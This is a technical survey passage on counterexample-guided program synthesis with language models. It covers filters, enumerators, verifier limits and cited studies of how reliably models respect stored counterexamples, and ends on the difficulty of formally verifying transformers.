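If a tenth of the samples are consistent, the probability that 20 samples all fail is $0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$. The loop needs 10 samples on average to find one that passes, and 44 to bring the probability of finding none below 1%. If only one sample in a hundred is consistent, 20 samples all fail 82% of the time, and the loop needs 459 to bring that probability below 1%.

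The fraction $q$ tends to fall as the store grows. The table shows this for a generator that ignores its store and draws one of the 136 intervals at random. The target is 3–9, and the four facts together rule out every other interval.

| Facts in the store | Intervals that fit | Chance that 20 samples all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 is inside | 52 | 0.007% |
| and 2 is outside | 13 | 13% |
| and 9 is inside | 7 | 35% |
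| and 10 is outside | 1 | 86% |

The filter ensures that every submitted candidate is consistent with the stored counterexamples, but the time needed to find one depends on the generator. A generator that learns from the counterexamples can keep $q$ high as the store grows.

An average value of $q$ can be misleading. Suppose a fifth of a model's samples are consistent on half of the stores, and none are on the other half. On average a tenth are consistent, but the probability that 20 samples all fail is 51%, not the 12% that the average implies, and drawing more samples hardly helps. The formula also fails for a deterministic generator, which returns the same candidate every time.

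### An early loop with a filter

Polgreen and colleagues built a loop of this kind in 2020 to find invariants. Their network uses beam search to produce up to 100 programs at once. A checking step runs these programs on the stored examples, starting with the most probable program, and passes those that fit the examples to an SMT solver.

This filter is lenient because some of the stored counterexamples may be wrong. If no candidate fits them all, the system submits the one that fits best. It also discards old counterexamples, so termination is not guaranteed. Suppose a candidate invariant is true when $x=10$ and false when $x=11$, and the program can move from 10 to 11. Either the invariant should be false at 10 or it should be true at 11, and the counterexample doesn't show which. The system labels the earlier state "false". If the correct invariant is true in both states, a strict filter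 would reject it for as long as that label stayed in the store.

The filter could avoid guessing by storing the implication "if 10 satisfies the condition, so does 11". Every correct invariant passes that test, so Lu's result would apply again and the system would not need to discard anything it had stored.

Polgreen and colleagues compared their system with three symbolic solvers, allowing up to 600 seconds per problem. The solvers included CEGIS(T), a variant of the loop whose counterexamples carry more information than a single input, and CVC4, an SMT solver that can also synthesize programs.

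| Method | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Network, no counterexamples | 12 | 13.7 s |
| Network with counterexamples | 21 | 46.3 s |
| Ordinary CEGIS | 23 | 1.5 s |
| CEGIS(T) | 26 | 74.3 s |
| CVC4 | 53 | 5.5 s |

The network with counterexamples solved almost as many problems as ordinary CEGIS, but took about thirty times as long on average. CVC4 did far better than either. But the network solved five problems that ordinary CEGIS missed, so running those two together would have solved 28. When the network and CVC4 both found a solution, the network's was usually shorter and easier to read. Training the network took 75 hours on one GPU, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

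Language models now do the same task with a simpler setup. In *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025), a reasoning model proposes an invariant and the SMT solver Z3 checks it. If the check fails, the repair prompt lists every earlier invariant but only the latest counterexample. The model's new answer then goes straight back to Z3. The list of invariants works as a blacklist, but a learner that sees only the latest counterexample can forget the older ones, as the interval learner did when it alternated between 3–15 and 0–11. A filter that checked each answer against all the earlier counterexamples would prevent this.

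### AutoCedar

In *AUTOCEDAR*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) apply the approach to access control, the rules that determine which users may do what. They explain that a language model can repeat an old mistake because it has no *version space*, the set of candidates that still fit every counterexample, which a symbolic learner can maintain. They call the property that language models lack "monotone elimination of prior failures".

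AutoCedar writes rules in Cedar, a language for access policies. It first sets a target of *floors*, which are sets of requests that the policy must allow, and *ceilings*, which limit what the policy may allow. In the paper's example, a musician shares an album. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. The model then writes a policy, and a symbolic compiler translates each floor and ceiling into a query for an SMT solver.

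To show a failure, Vatsa and colleagues removed the embargo rule from a correct policy. The compiler returned a request in which the producer downloads a track under embargo. AutoCedar turns such a result into a message containing the failed check, the counterexample and the direction in which to change the policy (here, to tighten it). It also keeps a history of the attempts, and if a candidate repeats an earlier one, it tells the model that the search is repeating itself. If 20 attempts fail, it stops, returns no policy and reports how many checks still fail.

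AutoCedar tests each candidate against the whole target instead of filtering it on stored counterexamples. It therefore catches every repeated mistake, but each one uses up an attempt. Its cycle detector informs the model but doesn't force it to propose something new.

Twenty attempts were more than enough for both models tested to solve all 221 benchmark tasks. GPT-5.5 at a low reasoning setting averaged 1.67 attempts and about 4 cents per task, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 2.51 attempts and about 2 cents. A typical GPT-5.5 run therefore had at most one refuted candidate, which left little opportunity for a later candidate to violate an earlier counterexample. The benchmark shows that the loop works on tasks like these, but it hardly tests whether a long store of counterexamples would cause trouble.

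Vatsa and colleagues also varied the information that GPT-5.5 received on 100 of the tasks.

| Information for the model | Attempts | Tasks solved | Average failed checks at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description and vocabulary | one | 85 | 15.58 |
| The same, plus the target | one | 84 | 0.27 |
| Unprocessed verifier output | repeated | 94 | 0.10 |
| AutoCedar's full messages | repeated | 100 | 0 |

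The model solved most tasks at the first attempt. Showing it the target brought the failed policies much closer to passing but didn't solve more tasks. With repeated attempts and plain verifier output, the model solved 94 tasks. With the full messages, it solved the other six for almost the same total cost ($5.83 against $5.73). Six tasks are too few to measure the benefit precisely. The full messages also combine directions, counterexamples and cycle warnings, so the comparison doesn't show which of these helped.

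### Replaying every stored case

When the candidate is a large program that an agent keeps editing, the filter becomes a *regression test*, which runs the program after every change on every input that caused an earlier failure. Programmers have long tested human-written code this way.

*Self-evolving network verifiers* (Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever, 2026) uses the method to extend a program of about 3,000 lines that predicts how computer networks route traffic. A coding agent edits the program, and the loop compares its predictions with those of a trusted simulator or of emulated routers. Any disagreement is a counterexample. After every edit, the loop reruns all the collected cases, so it never accepts a fix that breaks another case.

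They tried this on three new features with two coding agents, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. All six runs ended with a program that passed every stored case. The collections grew to between 582 and 648 cases in five runs and to 544 in the other, and each run cost between $19 and $42. Compiling that many cases into an output layer or a mask would be very hard for a program of this length, but replaying them is routine. The method still depends on the agent, since the loop failed to reach a passing program on any of the three features with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

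After the program passes, a second agent reads it and writes new cases designed to break it. In five of the six runs, at least one round of new cases exposed further errors. For one feature, both coding agents first followed the published standard for choosing between routes. The simulator applied two of the standard's steps in the opposite order, and the agents matched the simulator's order only after seeing counterexamples.

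Castle and Rubeck (2026), in *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches*, separate the two uses of a counterexample more sharply. The coding agent receives only one active failure at a time, with a written summary of the policy learned so far. A deterministic test, called the gate, runs all the stored cases after each repair. They prove that a program that passes the gate is correct on every stored case, in the respects the gate checks. This guarantees consistency with one store of counterexamples, and the proof is short because the gate has already run every case.

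In a demonstration on a small synthetic application, three versions of the method all passed the 8 stored cases, but they passed only 14, 16 and 17 of the 21 cases that the agent had never seen. The experiment used one model and one order of cases, so these differences are weak evidence that one version is better than another.

Castle and Rubeck let maintainers leave a case out of the gate if other cases protect the same rule. This is safe only if the remaining cases imply the missing one. In the interval problem, "12 is outside" becomes redundant once the store contains "5 is inside" and "10 is outside", because any interval that includes 5 and 12 must also include 10. For ordinary programs, such an implication is usually impossible to prove, so it's safer to keep the case unless running it takes a lot of compute.

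### Adding an exhaustive search

The main objection to a filter is that the loop can stall, because rejecting a failed candidate doesn't make the next one better. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) concedes that such systems are limited by the quality of the generator. It also shows how far repetition can take a small model, with GPT-4o-mini reaching 97% on one set of problems in a loop of 50 rounds that cost $2.48.

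For a finite class of candidates, the objection can be removed in principle by adding an *enumerator*, a simple program that goes through all the candidates in a fixed order. In each round, the loop draws up to, say, 20 samples from the network. If one passes the filter, it goes to the verifier. If none passes, the enumerator submits the next candidate on its list that does.

Each round now ends when the verifier accepts the candidate, the verifier adds a new counterexample to the store, or the enumerator reaches the end of its list. With a complete verifier, the loop must end within the same limit as with a symbolic generator, which is the number of candidates or the number of inputs, whichever is smaller. The quality of the network does not affect this limit.

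The enumerator never has to retry a rejected candidate, because the store only grows and the counterexample that ruled the candidate out stays in it. The enumerator therefore goes through its list at most once over the whole run. If it reaches the end without finding a candidate that fits the store, none exists, which proves that the problem is unrealisable. Both arguments fail if the loop discards counterexamples, as the 2020 system does.

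For infinite classes, the loop should take every second candidate from the enumerator, which lists them in order of size. If the enumerator ran only when the network failed, it might never run. Suppose the target is "3 and everything above", and the verifier always returns the next number that the candidate leaves out. The network could then propose 3–10, 3–11, 3–12 and so on forever, each wrong but consistent with the store at the time. With alternating turns, if a correct candidate is in position $m$ on the enumerator's list, the loop finds one after at most $m$ turns of the enumerator. If the list has no correct candidate, the loop may still run forever.

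The guarantee is useful in practice only if the list of candidates is short enough. An enumerator can go through all 136 intervals or 2,187 Boolean programs, but not the roughly $10^{170}$ token sequences that Polgreen and colleagues' network can write. For large classes, the enumerator finds small solutions, which the network may miss, and the network has to find the larger ones.

Egolf and Tripakis (2026), in *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance*, argue for a closer combination. They point out that samples from a language model are likely to include the same program several times, sometimes written differently. A filter also has to reject bad programs one at a time. Suppose the task is to insert a number into a list, and the model has begun a program that returns the empty list whenever its input is empty. Every completion of that program is wrong, but a filter would have to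 test each one separately. Their method uses stored counterexamples to discard the unfinished program and algebraic rules to avoid equivalent programs.

Egolf and Tripakis tested the method on 32 small recursive functions. The open model Qwen2.5, with 32 billion parameters, solved none by itself and 3 with a conventional mask. The best symbolic search without a language model solved 22, and combining the language model with symbolic search solved 30. The symbolic part contributed most of the successes here, so only filtering the output of an unconstrained model of this size would have worked badly. Egolf and Tripakis deliberately chose small models and make no claim about the largest ones, which would pass a filter more often.

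### The cost of filtering

Every rejected sample costs money. In AutoCedar's experiments, an attempt with GPT-5.5 cost about 2.4 cents. At that price, a round that needs ten samples to find a consistent one costs 24 cents, which most users would find affordable. If only one sample in a thousand is consistent, a round costs about $24, and a symbolic search or a mask becomes more attractive.

However, the filter saves verifier calls, which can be slow. Cunha (2026), in *Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design*, checked designs for small applications with a tool that explores all behaviour up to a given size. Checking one design took 35 seconds with up to three objects of each type and more than 12 minutes with up to four. Testing a candidate on a few dozen stored cases first would often be much faster.

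But the stored cases can be slow to run. In Protogeros and colleagues' system, each case requires two solver queries. Generated programs may also loop forever on a stored input, so the filter needs a time limit. That limit can reject a correct but slow program, in which case the filter no longer preserves every solution.

### When no candidate exists

Without an enumerator, a filter can't show that a problem is unrealisable. Even if it rejects a thousand samples, there may be a solution that the model rarely generates. The model's own prediction of whether a solution exists is also a guess.

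In one of Cunha's experiments, GPT-5.5 stopped and wrongly reported that no design could satisfy the examples it had received. The examples concerned a queue of messages that a system had failed to process. One allowed the system to empty the queue when its only message was marked as sensitive. Another forbade emptying the queue when it contained a second message. A design can satisfy both by checking whether other messages are in the queue, as the intended design did.

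A reliable answer requires a solver. AutoCedar uses one for part of the question before it writes a policy. If the conditions for some kind of access contradict each other, the symbolic compiler proves that no request can meet them all. AutoCedar then removes conditions one at a time until it has a minimal contradictory set to report. The targets that AutoCedar builds itself always have a solution, because joining the floors produces a policy that passes every check. That policy could serve as a fallback if the model failed. The benchmark's own targets can require more than the floors contain, so the model has to search for a solution to those.

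### Verifiers that only sample

A filter can apply only the counterexamples that the verifier finds. Many verifiers only run the candidate on a sample of cases. If the sample misses a fault, no counterexample enters the store and the loop accepts a wrong candidate.

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, studies this with language models that write simulators, which a planner then uses to decide how to act. The loop accepts a simulator if it reproduces $N$ independent random runs of the real system. If a fault shows up in a fraction $r$ of such runs, the test misses it with probability exactly $(1-r)^N$. The same formula gives the probability that a filter's samples all fail.

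One of the test systems is a cart on a track with a wall. In the setting where contact is rarest, only 0.24% of random runs reach the wall. A test with 100 runs would miss it 79% of the time, and reducing that to 5% would take about 1,250 runs. When the sample contained no contact with the wall, the language model wrote a simulator without one, and the test accepted it. The planner then drove towards a large reward beyond the wall and got stuck against it in every episode. A planner can therefore consistently run into a fault that random runs almost never reveal.

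Adding more cases of the same kind is an inefficient remedy. An SMT solver searches for a violation directly, and so does the second agent used by Protogeros and colleagues, although that agent may stop producing new attempts while faults remain. Exhaustive checks are stronger, but they only cover cases up to a fixed size. In most of Cunha's experiments, "verified" means that no violation exists with up to three objects of each type and ten steps. A larger violation would never reach the store, as with the verifier that reported only counterexamples below 100.

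### Candidates that meet the wrong specification

Even a perfect verifier only checks the candidate against the specification, which may differ from what people want. Vatsa and colleagues measured this gap on 200 access-control problems with independently constructed reference policies. Using GPT-6-Luna, AutoCedar produced a policy that allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the model wrote the policy directly. Three of the other 22 runs didn't finish. In the remaining 19, the policy passed every check, but the specification was wrong. In 16 of these, the specification required the policy to allow requests that the reference denied.

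A generator that respected every earlier counterexample would still have made the same 19 mistakes, because each policy met the target it was given. Fixing them requires fixing the target, so a person or another model reviews each part of the target before AutoCedar writes the policy. In the album example, a vocabulary that gave each user a role such as "band member" would let members of any band download the album. Later checks could not detect this error because they all use the same vocabulary.

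In a starker case from Cunha, the specification forbids a queue of failed messages to contain any message labeled as sensitive, because the queue's contents often end up in less protected storage. GPT-5.5 produced a verified design in each of three runs. Two of the designs removed the label and kept the message. In the third, no one could add the label to a message already in the queue. All three designs satisfied the rule but left sensitive data in the queue.

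Cunha then added short examples of behaviour that the design should allow or reject, and the verifier could check these along with the rule. In 10 of 12 design problems, a minimal set of examples was enough for all three runs to produce the intended design. In one of the other two, the system was supposed to rescue all the other messages before deleting a sensitive one. The example contained two messages, and the model wrote a rule that worked only when there were exactly two. After Cunha added an example with three messages, all three runs produced the intended design.

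## Whether language models respect the counterexamples they are shown

The more often a model proposes candidates that contradict the stored counterexamples, the more a filter has to reject. If current models almost never did this, masks and special output layers would hardly be needed, and the simplest plan would be to put the counterexamples in the prompt and wait for even better models.

### The case for relying on better models

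With a sound verifier, a lapse wastes time but never lets a wrong answer through. Models have also improved quickly, and on long tasks a small gain in reliability goes a long way. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the size of this effect. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently, and never corrects an error. The number of steps it can complete with an overall chance of success $s$ is then

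$$H=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

If the model gets each step right 99% of the time, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the task it can complete half the time ten times longer.

Their measurements show large gains of this kind on a task where models had to look up numbers in a dictionary and keep a running total. In a single response, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete even four steps without writing out its working, while its reasoning version, R1, completed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100. AutoCedar may also support this view, since GPT-5.5 usually wrote an acceptable policy before it had more than one counterexample to remember.

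### How rare the lapses must be

By the same arithmetic, a candidate must be very reliable on each counterexample to have a good chance of fitting a long store. If it is correct on each stored counterexample independently with probability $p$, it fits all $n$ with probability $p^n$. For 50 counterexamples, that probability is 61% when $p = 0.99$ and 95% when $p = 0.999$.

In a CEGIS loop, each time a counterexample is added to the store, the model has to produce a new candidate that satisfies all the stored counterexamples. From the first counterexample through the fiftieth, its candidates face $1+2+\dots+50=1{,}275$ tests. The last column of the table gives the chance of passing all of them.

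| Reliability on each case | Fits 10 cases | Fits 50 cases | Fits 600 cases | No lapse while the store grows from 1 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 0.2% | 0.0003% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 55% | 28% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94% | 88% |

Six hundred cases is realistic, since the stores in Protogeros and colleagues' experiment grew to about that size.

But stored cases are rarely independent, because they all test the same program and some follow from others. If a candidate has a 99% chance of fitting each of 50 cases, its chance of fitting them all could be anywhere from 50%, if it never fails more than one case, to 99%, if any failure means failing all of them. Finding where real models fall in that range requires measuring them.

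### Learning regular expressions from a teacher

The study by Liu and colleagues is the closest to a real CEGIS loop with a long store of counterexamples. Their models learn *regular expressions*, patterns that describe sets of strings. For example, `(a b + a c)*` describes every sequence of the blocks "ab" and "ac", because `+` means "or" and `*` means "repeated any number of times".

The model is given strings labeled as inside or outside the target set and proposes an expression. The teacher, which has the target expression, converts both expressions into finite automata, simple machines that read a string one character at a time. It then builds an automaton that accepts exactly the strings on which the two disagree, and draws counterexamples from it. If that automaton accepts nothing, the candidate is correct, so the teacher is a complete verifier.

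Liu and colleagues add three aids to this basic loop:

- Grouped counterexamples cover many strings at once. `S[0-9]#run` stands for ten strings, from `S0#run` to `S9#run`, and the candidate must get all ten right.
- Reflection returns the model's previous expression and its short explanation along with the new counterexamples, and asks what went wrong.
- A repair loop tests each new expression on every string stored so far. If the expression is invalid or mislabels a string, the model receives the errors and tries again, up to three times per round.

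The experiments used simple expressions over three letters and extended expressions over letters, digits and `#`, which add operators such as negation. Difficulty depends mostly on *star depth*, the number of repetitions nested inside each other, so `(a* b)*` has depth 2. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the open model gpt-oss-120b found the exact target. In the first setting, the model received up to 3,000 random labeled strings and no counterexamples.

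| Expressions | Random strings | Grouped counterexamples | With reflection and repair as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, depth 1 | 50.8 | 92.1 | 100 |
| Simple, depth 3 | 27.0 | 61.9 | 77.8 |
| Simple, depth 4 | 3.2 | 23.8 | 38.1 |
| Extended, depth 1 | 66.7 | 77.8 | 84.1 |
| Extended, depth 2 | 38.9 | 68.5 | 74.1 |

Counterexamples help the model, and most of the benefit comes from the counterexamples themselves. Grouping them also helps. On simple expressions of depth 2, the full method succeeded 85.7% of the time with grouped counterexamples and 47.6% with single strings.

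A better model helps at least as much. On simple expressions of depth 4, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort succeeded in 18 of 21 runs (85.7%). The 95% confidence interval is about 65% to 95%, so the true rate is probably well above 38.1%. At depth 2, raising the effort from medium to the highest level increased GPT-5.4's success rate from 47.6% to 95.2%, while gpt-oss-120b succeeded in 85.7% of runs.

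### Why success does not measure consistency

Liu and colleagues report that candidates sometimes failed to fit examples in the prompt, although the prompt told the model to check every example before answering. They added the repair loop for this reason. They don't report how often it happened, even in their appendices, which cover success by automaton size, the accuracy of intermediate expressions on 800 test strings, and token costs.

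Success rates don't measure whether a model's candidates respect the stored counterexamples. A run succeeds if the model eventually finds the exact target, even if earlier candidates contradicted the store, and a run can fail even though every candidate was consistent with it.

Removing the repair loop is the nearest thing to a test of consistency.

| Simple expressions | Full method | Without the repair loop |
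|---|---|---|
| Depth 1 | 100% (21 of 21) | 85.7% (18) |
| Depth 2 | 85.7% (18) | 66.7% (14) |
| Depth 3 | 76.2% (16) | 66.7% (14) |

The loop probably helped, but the comparison doesn't show that consistency was the reason. Every repair attempt also includes a check against the target, so the full method gets up to three chances per round to match it instead of one. On extended expressions, removing the loop lowered success only from 81.0% to 76.2% at depth 1 and left it unchanged at 77.8% at depth 2.

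The repair loop also does not reject every candidate that mislabels a stored string. It gives each candidate a score, half for being valid and half for the share of stored strings it labels correctly. After three attempts, it keeps the candidate with the highest score. A valid expression that mislabels one string in a hundred scores 0.995 and can become the round's result.

In another variant, the model wrote ten expressions per round and the program kept the one with the best score. This variant did no better than a single expression without repair (61.9% against 71.4% at depth 2, and 61.9% for both at depth 3). Evidently, choosing the most consistent of several guesses is not enough if none is close to the target.

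### Counting the misfits

An older benchmark, *CodeARC* (2025), does measure consistency directly. It gives a model ten input-output examples of a hidden Python function. The model can query the function on other inputs and submit a program to a testing tool that searches for a counterexample. OpenAI's o3-mini was the strongest of the 18 models. Its first program fitted all ten original examples in 67.6% of 2,228 problems, so about a third of its first programs contradicted an example in the prompt. The first program passed the testing tool in 38.9% of problems.

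The failures probably weren't independent, because a program built on a wrong idea tends to fail on many examples at once. If they had been, a 67.6% chance of satisfying all ten examples would mean about a 96% chance on each one and only a 14% chance of satisfying all of fifty.

The result is a year and a half old, and o3-mini couldn't run its own programs. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) found the same weakness on 125 competition problems, where o3-mini submitted 45 more solutions that failed on the sample inputs printed in the problem than human contestants did, but the contestants could run the samples before submitting.

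A current coding agent can also run candidate programs on earlier counterexamples, which should prevent many lapses. But this is a check outside the generator, like a filter. If the agent decides when to run the check, the check protects the loop only when the agent runs it and acts on the result.

### Many requirements at once

For newer models, the best evidence comes from tasks with many instructions at once. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) asked 15 models for short texts that met between 1 and 12 requirements. A prompt might ask for an essay with exactly three paragraphs, no letter "e" and no word longer than eight characters. A program checked every requirement, and Vasileva excluded combinations that no text could satisfy.

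GPT-5.5 did best, meeting 79.8% of the individual requirements and satisfying all of them in 64.2% of its responses. The share of responses that satisfied every requirement fell below half at seven requirements per prompt for GPT-5.5, at six for Claude 4.7 Opus, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models.

These rates are far below 99%, partly because some requirements are unusually hard for language models. Counting words and avoiding letters are difficult for a model that works in tokens, but including a given word is easy. A counterexample such as "2 belongs outside" is closer in difficulty to including a word. Some of the apparent lapses were also answers that ran out of space, since Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when its response limit went from 4,096 tokens to 16,384.

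For a store of counterexamples, how failures combine matters more than the exact scores. Vasileva measured how often two requirements failed together, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means they always fail together. The average was 0.067, which supports the multiplication in the table above. But pairs that depended on the same feature, such as the number of sentences, reached about 0.5. Since all stored counterexamples test the same program, their failures probably cluster more than those of unrelated writing rules.

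At eight requirements, the models on average met 41% of individual requirements and satisfied all eight in 5.7% of responses. If every model met each requirement independently 41% of the time, less than 0.1% of responses would satisfy all eight. So the 5.7% must come mainly from the stronger models, or from failures that cluster more than the pairs suggest.

When Vasileva let three models try each prompt five times, their success rates rose by at most 22 to 24 percentage points, whereas independent attempts would have added 51 to 54. The models tended to fail on the same prompts each time. A filter's samples could likewise fail together on a difficult store.

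Smaller studies agree that reliability falls as requirements accumulate, but the decline isn't always gradual. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, who asked 20 models to include between 10 and 500 given keywords. The strongest models stayed steady up to a certain number of keywords and then declined more sharply. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) gave GPT-4o mini rules for replacing words in a meaningless text. The model could follow 37 or 38 rules with 95% of the replacements correct, but only about half as many when the text had the highest density of words to replace. A model's performance with ten counterexamples may therefore be a poor guide to its performance with several hundred.

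### Mistakes that come back

Studies of code repair test whether later changes break code that worked earlier. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked six models to extend programs for 542 small Python tasks over eight turns, for example by adding input validation, then caching, then a class structure. They reran the original tests after every turn. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the tasks lost behaviour that had been correct earlier.

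Some of these losses may come from the requests themselves. Quality fell most when the model had to add validation or accept new types of input, and a reasonable reading of such a request can conflict with an old test. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, are also no longer the strongest.

Ma and colleagues compared several remedies, and only one helped every model. It reran the earlier tests and, after a failure, returned to the last passing version and let the model try once more. With this check, quality at the last turn rose from 75.8% to 87.9% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 31.6% to 47.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. A model that kept meeting earlier requirements without the check would have gained nothing from it.

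Other loops show similar backsliding. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) followed repairs to code that configures servers and networks. In 28.5% of 5,968 scenarios, some security check passed, failed and passed again, or the reverse. The regressions that the loop corrected took 1.2 further rounds to fix on average. In *Verifiable LLM-Guided Focal SMT Solving for Quantified Arrays* (2026), the prompt lists the model's earlier unsuccessful suggestions to an SMT solver. About 60% to 65% of the items the model suggested in later rounds had appeared before. These repeats aren't necessarily mistakes, because the solver may need an old suggestion together with a new one.

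There is also evidence that recent models seldom break old behaviour during short repairs. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) gave ChatGPT-5 and GLM-5 at most two rounds to fix security flaws, with tests after each round. Repairs broke working functions only once for each model in JavaScript and once for ChatGPT-5 in PHP. When a repair failed, the model had usually changed the wrong part of the program. However, two rounds are too few to test how well a model remembers a large store of counterexamples.

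### Why lapses happen

One proposed cause is copying. A refuted candidate usually stays in the prompt, and language models tend to repeat text they have just seen. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this with small models that call software tools. Let $C$ be the prompt before a failed action $a$, and let $o$ be the error message. The *corrective gain* is

$$G=\log\pi(a\mid C)-\log\pi(a\mid C,a,o),$$

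where $\pi$ is the probability that the model writes the action. A positive value means that the failure made the model less likely to repeat itself.

The value was negative for all six models. The average probability of the failed action, out of four possible actions, rose from 0.06 to 0.54. To find the reason, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. The rise was nearly as large, and the text of the failed action accounted for 83% of it. Telling the model not to repeat the action made no difference. Replacing the action's exact text with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

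These models have at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the effect isn't universal. A follow-up, *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026), repeated the test with eight small models playing Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello. Four became clearly more likely to repeat a failed move, while Llama 3.2 1B became less likely to. The effect appeared for illegal moves but not for legal moves that lost the game. In a family of models saved at different stages of training, a stage that teaches a model to prefer better answers removed most of the effect.

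The game results also separate failed moves that the model would have played from those it would not. The first kind is closer to a CEGIS loop, where the model itself chose every refuted candidate. Recording a failure made these moves less likely, but the models still repeated 38% of them when they always picked the most probable token. So even when feedback makes a refuted candidate less likely, it may be too weak to change the next candidate.

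Sinha and colleagues found a broader form of the problem. They edited the history of the running-total task to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the history contained, the more errors the model made at the hundredth turn. Larger models were just as vulnerable, but reasoning models weren't affected. This matters for CEGIS because when a prompt lists earlier candidates, all of them are failures.

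Checking every stored counterexample is also a lot of work for a model that can't run code. Testing an expression on 50 strings of 32 characters means following it through 1,600 characters, close to the 2,100 steps GPT-5 managed on a simpler task. Liu and colleagues allow up to 250 new counterexamples per round for 12 rounds, which could mean nearly 90,000 characters for a single candidate. A model would have to skip most of that work and rely on spotting the pattern. This explanation fits the large gain GPT-5.4 made at higher effort.

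A model can also retain an old requirement and still break it, because the most obvious fix for the latest failure conflicts with that requirement. Ma and colleagues classified 384 failures by hand and found that the main type was such conflicts, rather than simple forgetting. Better memory wouldn't prevent these failures. The model has to search for a program that satisfies both the old requirement and the new one, as a symbolic generator does.

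### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies measures how often a leading model contradicts a long list of counterexamples. Liu and colleagues could begin to measure this without new experiments, because their repair loop already lists the strings that each candidate mislabels and they could publish the counts.

A full test would collect stores of one to several hundred counterexamples from real CEGIS runs. A symbolic solver would first confirm that some candidate fits each store. Researchers would then draw several candidates per store from the strongest current models and run each candidate on every stored case, before any filtering or repair. They should also record which counterexamples the candidates fail, because a model that fails on the oldest ones needs a different remedy from one that fails at random.

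Four comparisons would help to separate the causes:

- with and without the text of refuted candidates in the prompt, to test for copying
- at low and high reasoning effort, to test whether checking is the bottleneck
- with and without the ability to run code
- on stores that the model's own mistakes produced and on stores of random examples, because a loop concentrates on the model's weak points

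The number of stores matters more than the number of samples from each. If 3,000 independently chosen stores produced no lapses, the researchers could be 95% confident that the lapse rate was below one in a thousand for stores of that kind.

If the rate stayed that low even for stores of several hundred cases, the defenders of better models would be right in practice, and a filter would hardly ever reject anything. If lapses became more common as the store grew but were spread evenly over stores, a filter would restore consistency with a few extra samples. The repeated failures in Vasileva's experiment suggest a third possibility, that the model handles most stores well but every sample fails on a few. On those stores a filter would reject everything the model wrote, and the loop would need a symbolic search to make progress.

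## Whether proofs can reach frontier language models

If a leading model passed 3,000 such tests without a lapse, we would know that its lapses are rare, but only a proof about the model could show that they never happen. The proofs described so far concern networks with at most 138 million parameters, and most cover small changes to a single input. A frontier language model is far larger, and a proof about it would have to cover every store of counterexamples it might receive.

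### What changes with scale

In the 2026 verification competition, the range of inputs that a claim covered affected difficulty more than the network's size, which was a poor predictor. Language models accept a vast range of inputs. Size is still the most obvious difference, as the open model Llama 2 70B has about 500 times as many parameters as the competition's largest image classifier.

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^{10}\approx10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens. A store of several hundred counterexamples takes thousands of tokens, and even a thousand tokens allow about $10^{4699}$ prompts. Like the inputs to Polgreen and colleagues' network, prompts are separate points, not continuous regions. "12 is inside" and "12 is outside" differ in one token but require different candidates. A tool could draw a single box around the *embeddings* of all the tokens, the lists of numbers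 that represent them inside the model. Almost no point in that box would correspond to a token, and the claim might fail at one of the other points even if it held for every real prompt.

A language model also runs many times per output, once for every token it writes, whereas a classifier processes its input once. Each token becomes part of the next input. A candidate of 100 tokens takes 100 runs, and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it starts the candidate. Until recently, the competition's specification language couldn't express a property that involves several runs of the same network. Ladner and colleagues report that a new version, released in 2026, allows a specification to declare several networks. This helps engineers state such properties, but proving them is as hard as before.

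Many things that people want from a language model, such as honesty, have no agreed formal statement, so a verifier has nothing to check. Consistency is easier to state when the candidates are programs, because $\varphi(c,x)$ defines exactly what a violation is, but it is still very hard to prove.

### Why attention is hard to bound

Most current language models are *transformers*, networks in which each token gathers information from other tokens through *attention*. An attention head computes a query $q$ for the current token, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for each token $j$ that it can read. If the query has $d$ entries, then

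$$s_j=\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d},\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_j a_j v_j .$$

The output is an average of the values, weighted by how well each key matches the query.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) shows how to quickly find the exact worst case for the softmax in an attention head if each score has a known range. Suppose a head reads three tokens with values 0, 1 and 4, and each $e^{s_j}$ can be anything from 1 to 2. To minimize the output, we set $e^{s_j}$ to 2 for the smallest values and to 1 for the rest. The four possible places to switch from 2 to 1 give outputs of 1.67, 1.25, 1.2 and 1.67, so the minimum is 1.2. With $K$ tokens, this method checks $K+1$ cases instead of all $2^K$ combinations of extremes.

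They built this into a verifier and tested it on small networks that classify handwritten digits. When the task was to tell 0 from 1, the share of correctly classified images with a proof of stability rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits and smaller changes to the pixels, it rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%. On artificial attention problems, the verifier certified 18% of cases with 4-token inputs and none with 32-token inputs.

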